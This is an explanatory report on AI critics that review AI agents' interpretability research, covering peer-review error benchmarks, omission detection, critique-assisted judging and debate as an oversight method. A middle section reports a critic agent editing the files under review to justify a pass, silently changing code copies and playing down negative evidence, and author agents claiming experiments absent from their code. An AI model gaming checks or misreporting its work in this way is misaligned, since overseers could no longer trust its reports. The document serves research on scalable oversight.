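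The author agent ran the right control and then ignored the result. A critic that only checked whether a control existed would have passed the project. How strongly the ratio counts against the circuit depends on how much the effects of random ablations vary, and backup components could have hidden part of the circuit's effect. But the experiment still gave the agent no reason to call the circuit important.

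### Numbers that came from the wrong place

In the acronym project, a rerun revealed a problem that the human expert had not found. The rerun's correlation differed from the reported one by more than 8%, above the checklist's 5% limit, and the same gap appeared in all three runs. The gap came from the line of code that used only the first 20 examples.

The critic missed a similar fault in a project on how models handle instructions in different languages. The author agent had reported a support value of +0.13 for one neuron as if it described the whole task. A human expert traced the value to the translation part alone.

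A rerun could miss this error because the value was a real output of the code, so repeating the calculation would produce it again. To find the error, a reviewer has to trace the number to its source and compare that source with the wording of the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) suggests that such errors are common in AI agents' papers outside interpretability. People labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions, and about four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A critic that checks only whether a number appears somewhere in the results will accept most of these errors.

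Experts also made mistakes. In a project on how models represent uncertainty, the expert objected that the author agent had switched to GPT-2 Medium without justification. The critic found that the code switched models only after the first one failed to load. That explains the change, though the author agent should still have mentioned it in the report.

### Reading the report and running the code

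To measure the value of running code, Bai and colleagues tested two critics with less access. One was given the whole repository but couldn't run anything, and the other was given only the final report. The table shows their agreement with the experts.

| What the critic could use | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repository, with execution | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
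| Full repository, no execution | not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

The paper summarises these results as a fall in agreement to about 45%, the average of the report-only critic's three scores. Those scores varied widely between areas. On coherence, the report-only critic came within five points of the full system. The comparison isn't exact, because the report-only critic skipped the questions about following instructions, but it suggests that a critic can judge much of the fit between evidence and conclusion just by reading the report.

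The low scores in the other two areas are partly due to the test's design. A critic that couldn't see the code didn't know whether a block ran, but still had to answer "pass" or "fail". Both weaker critics tended to answer "fail". The experts had passed most items, so failing too many was enough to lower agreement. The result shows that a critic needs to run code to answer questions about running code, but it doesn't measure how many false mechanism claims a report-only critic would accept.

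A careful reader can find some problems in code without running it. Access to the repository raised agreement on reproducibility from 26.4% to 57.2% before the critic ran anything. The 20-example limit was visible in a single line of code. In a human-written project on removing concepts from language models, the critic and the expert both noticed that the repository had no code for two experiments that the paper reported. Tan described an IOI-style project in which the author agent's "validation" only checked whether each component was on the list of components it had been given, without running the network. In *MechEvalAgent*, a blog post on the same early version, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) reported that author agents had claimed ablation studies that were absent from their code. In the acronym project, however, the critic learned where to look from the rerun.

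Evidence from outside interpretability is mixed on how much running the code matters. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks claims in machine-learning papers. On 28 papers with code, preventing the system from running the code raised the rate at which it wrongly endorsed claims only from 6.5% to 8.0%. Across the wider set of papers, removing its check of the experimental design nearly doubled that rate, from 6.8% to 12.7%. Running the code probably mattered less than in MechEvalAgent because the system was judging whether papers' claims held up, while many of MechEvalAgent's questions were about the code itself.

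Rerunning the code can reproduce every reported number without revealing a paper's main fault. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI reviewer reran the code for five drafts by autonomous research agents, on topics other than interpretability, and reproduced the reported numbers every time. Its main objections were to the interpretation. One agent had tested whether adding text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) improved a prediction. Control runs with shuffled embeddings or different random seeds changed the result as much as the real embeddings did. The agent had written a rule beforehand that it would qualify its claim if this happened, but it left the qualification out of the abstract. After the review, it wrote that it had not established any gain from the embeddings.

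The agents in that study fully or partly adopted all 40 of the reviewer's findings. This shows that the reviews changed the drafts, but not which findings were right, because the agents adopted all of them at least in part.

### How far to trust the MechEvalAgent results

The three experts all co-wrote the paper, and only one of them reviewed each project, so we can't tell how often two experts would have agreed. If experts agree with each other on only 85% of answers, the critic is doing about as well as this test can show, but if they agree on 98%, it falls well short. The experts also knew what the system was meant to find when they rated its output. The projects contained no planted errors, so these figures leave out any faults that both the expert and the critic missed.

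The critic and the author agent were probably the same model. Bai and colleagues used Claude Code as their only critic, and both the critic and the author agent used Scribe, a tool that lets coding agents run notebooks and record the results. The appendix describes replication as a test of whether "the same model, in a fresh session" can reproduce the results. A fresh session doesn't remove habits that the two sessions share, so the second may carry out a plan with a poorly chosen control just as the first did. The ten human-written repositories are the only projects in the study that clearly avoid this problem.

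Memory is another problem for the ten replications. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 knew the published IOI circuit but never mentioned recognising the task while analysing it, and seldom used the original paper's terms. MechEvalAgent's check for memorised information could easily find nothing in such a case. Matching a published answer is also less reassuring if that answer is inaccurate. Haklay and colleagues examined a head in the small model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head". Across 150 ordinary text samples, it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time.

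The critic sometimes broke its instructions. In early runs, it edited the source files under review to justify a pass, although this was forbidden. It also played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. When told to copy code and rerun it exactly, it occasionally ran only some of the functions or changed the copy without saying so. In other cases, it failed a block as redundant even though it acknowledged in its explanation that the block fixed an earlier error, and it had been told to allow such fixes.

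A silent edit is worse than an ordinary mistake because the critic is testing a different experiment from the one in the report, so a pass is not evidence for the reported result. Bai and colleagues restricted the critic's access to files, tracked every change with version control and tightened the prompts, which they say nearly solved the problem. File restrictions are more dependable than prompts because the critic had already ignored written instructions. Altered copies are harder to prevent because the critic needs a copy it can edit to rerun the code, but a reviewer can catch them by automatically comparing the copy with the original.

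### Later evidence from interpretability

No later study has repeated this comparison on a larger set of mechanism reports, but three have used language models to assess interpretability research in other ways. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), models took claims from published interpretability papers and placed each claim and its method on a rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. A claim on a higher rung than its method counted as an overclaim.

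| Model | Claims rated | Share rated as overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 186 | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 166 | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 186 | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 186 | 34.4% |

All four models found overclaiming common, but GPT-5.2 flagged about 30 more of the 186 claims than DeepSeek-V3 did. Agreement was moderate, between 0.52 and 0.64 depending on the type of paper, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A researcher who used only one of these models would get a rate of overclaiming that depended heavily on which one they chose.

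Models seem to judge more consistently when they have an answer key, which a critic of a new finding lacks. Khan and colleagues compared their two model graders with human graders on 68 descriptions of circuit components and measured agreement of 0.76 on a similar scale.

*Mechanist* compares people and models as reviewers of the same interpretability experiments. Three AI systems each tried to test the central claims of 16 recent papers, working from the claim alone. Three human experts, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol then scored the 48 attempts on criteria such as whether the controls were suitable, whether causal claims rested on real interventions and whether the conclusions matched the numbers. Both groups rated the Mechanist system the most reliable, but the experts favored it more strongly. They put it 9 to 13 points ahead of Claude Code and first in all nine research topics. The model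 judges gave it smaller leads and, in the comparison by topic, ranked it first in only five.

The paper suggests that the experts were more sensitive to subtle errors in method. In one experiment, for example, Claude Code replaced the required technique for steering a model with a different one and used a fixed steering strength without checking whether it was suitable. This explanation is reasonable, but models that used a narrower range of scores would also produce smaller gaps.

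Experts can also object to the whole line of reasoning. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who had written two earlier papers reviewed agents' work on the same problems and rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a network that makes predictions from tables of data. When none worked, it concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Such a conclusion would be unsupported even if every number in the report were correct and all the code ran.

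## How many errors do AI critics catch, miss and invent?

The best measurements of AI critics come from studies of scientific peer review. Researchers there have tested critics on papers containing hundreds of errors whose locations the researchers already knew, which Bai and colleagues' interpretability study did not do. These papers are only a stand-in for mechanism reports, because people wrote most of them, on subjects such as psychology and astrophysics, and the critic often sees just the finished text. Nobody has yet shown that a critic's score on such papers predicts its score on claims about attention heads.

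A critic's recall is the share of real faults that it finds, and its precision is the share of its objections that are correct. If a report has 10 faults and a critic makes 20 objections, of which 6 each identify a different fault and 14 are wrong, its recall is 60% and its precision is 30%. Neither number means much alone, because a critic can increase its recall by objecting to more things.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models tested, but it found only 21.1% of those errors (recall), and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91 (precision). The models date from early 2025, and later ones are much stronger.

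The precision figure was also low because the benchmark counted any objection that didn't match a known error as wrong, even if it identified a real fault that nobody had reported. The two percentages imply that o3 raised nearly four objections per paper, while the average paper had about one known error. A critic that raised as many objections and found every known error would still have had a precision of only about 29%. SPOT also has little bearing on the faults that matter most in a mechanism report, because it contains only two errors in the category that includes missing controls, compared with 37 faulty equations or proofs and 27 duplicated images.

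### Planting errors in papers

Researchers can insert errors into published papers instead of relying on errors that authors have admitted. They change a sentence or an equation so that it is wrong, then give the altered paper to the critic. Another model checks whether any of the critic's objections describes the change. Recall is easy to measure this way, but precision is harder because the original paper may have faults of its own.

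Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 kinds, ranging from wrong statistics to unjustified generalisation. GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. GPT-5.5 may have caught more partly because it commented on more of each paper, making 512 comments in total to Reviewer3's 125. Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct.

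The score of 71 also depends on how hard Litvak made the test. The models easily caught the errors in the first version, so Litvak replaced them with subtler ones, partly by deleting text.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed any that looked like typos or left the paper correct. The best critic was GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. It caught 71.6% of the errors in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt.

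The best critic caught 85% of errors in experimental design and analysis (such as reversing cause and effect), 83% of false claims, 70% of reasoning errors and 47% of small changes to equations. Unsupported inferences in mechanism reports are most like the first two types, which is encouraging because the critic caught those most often.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. General errors included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results. The table shows the percentage of errors that four of the twelve critics each caught, with astrophysics first and machine learning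 second.

| Critic | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |

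Skepthical is the researchers' own system, in which separate agents must run code, check algebra and fetch cited papers. The last two rows both show Claude Code with the same model and tools, and only the instructions differ. Claude Code read the astrophysics papers and replied when its instructions were a single sentence. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers, and its recall more than doubled.

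Even then it never fetched a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical had to fetch cited papers, and it caught many more citation errors in astrophysics. It did not have this advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew that literature. It is therefore safer to build an important check into the system than to let the critic decide whether to do it.

With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 46% of the small equation changes in Nguyen and colleagues' test, but between 74% and 91% of the mathematical errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test. The share of errors caught evidently depends as much on the errors as on the critic, so none of these percentages is a general recall rate.

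Planted errors may also be easier for the critic to catch than natural ones, because a model that writes errors may produce the kind that other models detect. But some planted errors are not wrong, and counting them as misses understates the critic's recall. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not wrong. If that sample is typical and the critic missed every error that was ambiguous or not wrong, it caught 87% of the valid errors, compared with 71.6% of all the planted ones.

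Litvak also spread the errors evenly across the kinds on the list, but nobody knows how often each kind occurs in real papers. If authors most often make the mistakes that critics are worst at finding, a score of 71 overstates how well critics would do on real papers.

### Faults that leave nothing to read

Pooling every system's comments raised the number of Litvak's errors caught to 93. The seven remaining errors were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public plan that researchers file before a study) and a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, the authors could have tried many measures and reported only those that worked, but none of the critics asked about this.

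A missing control is also an omission. A report that describes ablating one head, without mentioning random heads as a comparison, may contain no false sentences. The critic can find the fault only by identifying the missing comparison. Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls out of their benchmark, partly because such faults rarely have a clear right answer.

Models have trouble identifying what is missing from a text even when they also have the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and records of code changes. They gave models both versions and asked which lines were missing. A short program could do this perfectly. The best of 14 models scored 71% on F1, which combines recall and precision, and no model scored above 40% on code changes.

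The models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. Three of them scored at least 86% at finding lines from Harry Potter that the researchers had inserted into poems and code changes. The same three averaged about 39% at finding lines deleted from these two kinds of text.

Fu and colleagues think attention is the cause. An attention head sets how much information it takes from each available position by comparing that position's key with a query from the current position. A deleted line has no position, so it has no key for the query to match. To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. With the markers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and its score on code changes from 36% to 65%.

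The experiment supports the explanation but does not prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which could help even if the explanation is wrong. The result also doesn't offer a remedy for critics of mechanism reports, because they have neither the complete original nor a marker showing where a control is missing.

*AbsenceBench* tested models from 2025 on literal deletions, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with medical notes. The researchers gave a model the transcript of a consultation and had it assess a doctor's note about it. They made flawed copies of good notes by adding, changing or removing a fact. Across eight versions of the test, the model rated the flawed copy below the good one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had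 been removed, where guessing would give 50%.

Telling the model to look for omissions made it flag more complete notes as well as more incomplete ones. In one version, this instruction raised the share of incomplete notes that the model flagged from 10% to 40%, and the share of complete notes from 9% to 32%.

The model had to answer without reasoning first, so a critic that can reason before answering might do better. Human reviewers may not have the same weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

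### What a checklist of controls can repair

Fox and colleagues had more success when they had the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. This gave the model specific things to look for, such as the patient's allergy, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. A version with a separate check for each fact flagged 25% of the incomplete notes and 3% of the complete ones. A version that did everything in a single call flagged 37% and 6%, but without room to reason, the same prompt did little better than guessing.

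A checklist of expected controls does the same job for a mechanism report. The critic can use it to look for the result for random heads, the result for a network with random weights, or the number of prompts that the author agent held back for the final test. If the critic can't find one of these, it has a specific objection to make. A checklist question about unreported measures would probably have exposed the missing disclosures in Litvak's psychology paper.

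The method still missed most of the incomplete notes, and it often failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. For example, a doctor's conclusion might refer to an examination whose result is no longer in the note. A critic could miss the same kind of gap in a mechanism report if the summary mentions random controls but the results give no figures for them.

A checklist also covers only the controls someone put on it, and models are poor at writing complete lists. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". When the models judged one word at a time, their F1 scores ranged from 0.60 for the smallest to 0.77 for the largest. Scores fell to between 0.26 and 0.48 when the models had to list every word that fit. Models that reviewed such lists noticed a wrongly included item six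 to seven times as often as a missing one.

Giving GPT-5.1 time to reason almost eliminated its gap on tasks with a simple rule. Reasoning time helped less when models had to write a set of tests for a piece of code, where another model improved but GPT-5.1 did not. Choosing controls for a new mechanism claim seems closer to writing tests for code, because no short rule defines the complete set.

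People can write the general part of the checklist once, and the controls for ablation and patching are well known. The harder part is thinking of the alternative explanations specific to each claim, so that they can be checked. For example, a head that seems to carry a city's name may really be finding the person's name.

Finally, finding a control is not the same as reading its result, as the project on unanswerable questions showed.

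### How often are the objections wrong?

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of whether AI objections are correct. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI agents, which could open the supplementary files and any code. Each agent could make at most five criticisms per paper.

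The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper. If it scored at least 1, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table shows the share of all criticisms that were correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

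| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more likely to matter. The comparison favored the human, because the scientists picked the top-rated of up to three human reviewers after reading all the reviews. But the limit of five criticisms let the AI reviewers leave out their weaker points, whereas human reviews averaged nearly nine.

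Correctness is also partly a matter of opinion. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct. The averages are still useful, but a single rating is weak evidence that a particular objection was right or wrong.

The scientists' written comments explain many of the failures. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms (54 comments). For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps such material internal. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope.

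A critic of mechanism reports could make the same mistake by demanding every possible control for a modest claim, such as "ablating this head lowers accuracy on the prompts tested."

In 37 comments, the scientists said an AI reviewer had reported something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias in its climate models, although the paper gave an equation for the correction and explained it over several lines. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the agents' limited memory, because an agent that reads many files has to summarise earlier ones and can lose details. Critics can therefore report false omissions as well as overlook real ones. Before objecting that a control is missing, a critic should search the whole report, the appendices and the code for it.

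The AI reviewers also repeated one another. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, and counted a match when both reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs matched when both reviewers were AIs, compared with 3% when both were human.

Some of this gap comes from the length of the reviews. If two reviewers make four points each and share one, 1 of the 16 possible pairs of points matches. If they make eight points each and share two, they still share a quarter of their points, but only 2 of the 64 pairs match, which is half the rate. Human reviews were about twice as long as AI reviews, which would explain a twofold difference but not a roughly sixfold one. The matches include correct criticisms, so they show that AI reviewers notice similar things, not that they make the same mistakes.

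Zubeldia and colleagues found fewer wrong objections when they ran their critics on papers with no planted errors. Apart from two small specialised models, every critic had fewer than 9% of its objections judged false in astrophysics, and most had fewer than 10% in machine learning. Their count was more lenient than the scientists' ratings because they left out tentative objections and relied mainly on AI models to decide what was false.

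Among the stronger critics, 30% of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of the general ones. A critic's overall precision can therefore be high even when most of its objections of one type are wrong. The problem may be broader for critics that can't run code, since those in Bai and colleagues' study tended to mark as failed anything they couldn't check.

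### The cost of a wrong objection

A judge has to read wrong objections as well as right ones. If each takes t minutes to check and the critic's precision is P, the time the judge spends per real fault is

time per real fault = t / P

The table uses six minutes per objection, an invented but plausible figure, and assumes that each correct objection identifies a different fault.

| Precision | Wrong objections per real fault | Minutes per real fault |
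|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 82% | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 20 |
| 6% | 15.7 | 100 |

If the judge spends six minutes on each objection, lowering precision from 92% to 82% adds less than a minute per real fault, so the gap between the best human and the weakest AI reviewer in the *Nature* study would hardly matter. At SPOT's 6%, the judge would spend more than an hour and a half on each real fault. Without help from a critic, the experts in the MechEvalAgent study spent about 66 hours on 30 projects and recorded 87 failures, or one every 45 minutes. The judge would take longer than that per real fault if the critic's precision were below about 13%.

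Wrong objections probably take longer to check than right ones. A correct objection often points to a number that the judge can look up. To dismiss a false claim that a control is missing, the judge may have to search the report, its appendices and the code. If a right objection takes 4 minutes and a wrong one takes 15, the time per real fault is

4 + 15 × (1 − P) / P

This gives about 7 minutes at a precision of 82%, 14 minutes at 60% and 39 minutes at 30%.

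Precision also depends on how many faults there are to find. Suppose a critic catches 70% of the real faults and makes four wrong objections to every report. In a report with ten faults, it makes seven correct objections out of 11, a precision of 64%. In reports with one fault each, the same critic averages 0.7 correct objections out of 4.7, or 15%. If a judge spends six minutes checking each objection, the time spent per real fault rises from about 9 minutes to 40. A critic that looks efficient on papers with ten planted errors may waste a judge's time on careful reports, and this problem will grow as author agents improve.

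Listing more objections can uncover more faults, depending on the critic. Kim and colleagues also built an automated benchmark from 78 of their papers. In this benchmark, recall is the share of the human reviewers' best criticisms that the AI also made, and precision is the share of the AI's criticisms that another model judged correct, significant and well supported.

| Critic | Limit | Average criticisms | Precision | Recall |
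|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 94% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenAIReview | none | 18.6 | 58% | 41% |

When GPT-5.4 could make more criticisms, it found more faults and stayed just as accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 made four times as many criticisms in OpenAIReview, which uses different instructions, but its recall rose by only two points.

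These results also suggest that critics do worse on natural faults than on planted ones. GPT-5.4 caught 56 to 60 of Litvak's 100 planted errors, but matched only 27% to 42% of the human reviewers' best criticisms. Part of the difference is that reviewers' criticisms include matters of judgement, on which people also disagree. One human reviewer typically made only about 26% of the points another made.

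Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, measured how the number of comments to read grows as AI reviewers are added. Wu gave Claude Opus 4.7 different reviewer personas and ran it on 20 computer-architecture papers. Four AI reviewers matched 72% of the human reviewers' concerns and made 38 comments per paper, including 9 that no human had made. Ten matched 85% and made 94 comments per paper, including 29 that no human had made.

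Many of the 29 comments that Wu calls false alarms may be right, though somebody still has to read them to find out. In the *Nature* study, 82% of the AI criticisms that no human reviewer had made were correct.

Wu's system reduced the work of reading the comments by grouping similar ones and ranking the groups by how serious they were and how many AI reviewers had raised them. For a typical paper, the first ten groups covered 56% of the human concerns that the AI had matched, compared with 28% when the groups were in random order. But a mistake that several AI reviewers shared would also move towards the top.

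## Do critiques and debates lead judges to better verdicts?

A correct objection improves a verdict only if the judge upholds it. Suppose 10 of the 100 mechanism claims in a set of reports are false. A judge who accepts every claim gives 90 correct verdicts. A critic objects to 7 of the false claims and 10 of the true ones. A judge who upholds every objection gives only 87 correct verdicts. A judge who upholds 6 of the 7 correct objections and 2 of the 10 mistaken ones gives 94.

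These invented figures show how the same critic can make verdicts better or worse depending on the judge. Researchers have studied this mainly with summaries, computer code and exam questions, where it is easier to tell who was right.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. People who saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could use, edit or ignore, found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

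That could mean that people accepted bad critiques. To check, the researchers also used deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw its writer knew about. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The writers judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the extra criticisms were about as reliable as the rest.

Reviewers with critiques also gave model-written summaries lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 for reviewers without them. A summary has no agreed correct rating, so there is no way to tell whether the lower ratings were more accurate. The experiment shows that critiques helped people find flaws, but not that they led to better verdicts.

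Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model's critiques cover every flaw it can detect. They trained the same model both to classify whether an answer contained a flaw and to write critiques. They then chose the better of two answers to the same question in two ways, once using the model's yes-or-no score and once using its critiques, with a person judging how serious each criticism was. If choosing by score yields better answers than choosing by critique, the model is detecting something that its critiques leave out.

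Selecting answers by the score gave better results for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but not for addition or reading-comprehension tests. The gap on summaries showed no clear sign of shrinking with larger models. Some of what the score detects may not be flaws. The researchers suggest that a model could recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be weak.

Similarly, a critic might give a mechanism report a low score without being able to say which control is missing, and a judge can't check a score given without a reason. The score would still be worth asking for, because an expert could use it to decide which reports to read closely.

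### CriticGPT and the cost of finding more bugs

OpenAI tried a similar approach on code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise ChatGPT's answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

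CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

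predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The researchers could therefore adjust the bonus according to how many false alarms they would tolerate, but they didn't know which setting would lead to the best final judgements.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) compared people working alone, CriticGPT working alone, and people who edited CriticGPT's critiques. People alone invented the fewest bugs but wrote the least complete critiques. The joint critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented bugs, but more than the critiques people wrote alone. Reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. People with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

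In another test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read its critique and found a serious flaw in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers found flaws that serious in 6% of answers first rated flawless. These figures don't isolate the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to, which were probably worse to begin with.

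The code in these tests was short, and each bug was usually in one place. An objection that a mechanism report lacks a control or overstates its conclusion can depend on several parts of the report, so it may be harder for a reviewer to check.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

A critique gives the judge one side's case against an answer. In a debate, the other side can reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following procedure:

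1. Two models receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's last statement, so the dispute narrows until it reaches something the judge can check. The judge therefore doesn't have to examine every argument behind an answer.

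Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob asks for the count in each half of the range. Alice says four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false, since only 11 and 13 are prime. She has to lie about at least one half to make the total seven. Bob picks the second half, and Alice must divide it again. They continue until Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins.

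Narrowing 16 numbers to one took four divisions. A billion would take 30, but the judge would still only have to add up Alice's counts and check one number.

The general result uses the same idea. Let H(q, x, y) equal 1 if the judge sides with Alice after seeing question q, her argument x and Bob's reply y. Alice can be sure of winning if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

In other words, she has an argument that no reply can defeat. Longer debates add more arguments and replies to this formula. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

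Real debaters are imperfect and real judges make mistakes, so the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues say needs testing.

A dispute over a mechanism report might begin with whether a circuit explains a behaviour. The critic could narrow this to the role of one head, then to one ablation, and then to whether the code measured the effect on 20 examples or on the full dataset. A judge could check that last point without understanding the rest of the circuit.

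### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail if a false argument has no flaw that anyone can find. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, mostly on physics questions, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debater on the wrong side could build a long, complicated chain of argument that the other couldn't rebut simply and concisely.

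To take another example from prime numbers, suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so he knows that at least one of the ten statements is false but can't tell which. If he picks a range, Alice divides it into ten more, and he has the same problem again. Alice may not know where the factors are either.

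A judge could run the quick test in this case, but many disputes can't be settled that way. In the project where an author agent's circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, the critic could use that number to show that the evidence didn't support the conclusion, but not to identify which heads the agent had misunderstood. If the debate rules had required the critic to pick one faulty head, the author agent might have won by defending that head.

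*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then has to choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until the judge can check it directly.

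In the example with ten ranges and one false statement, Bob can give each statement a 90% chance of being true. If Alice can't find the false one either, she can only pick a statement at random and say that 90% is too low. Her reward is the truth value (1 or 0) minus Bob's probability. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

So she gains nothing on average from an argument whose flaw she can't find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice.

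However, Bob can also defeat some true arguments by assigning low probabilities to many of their steps. To win with a true argument, Alice needs it to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong when each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of studies favour a drug. The claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

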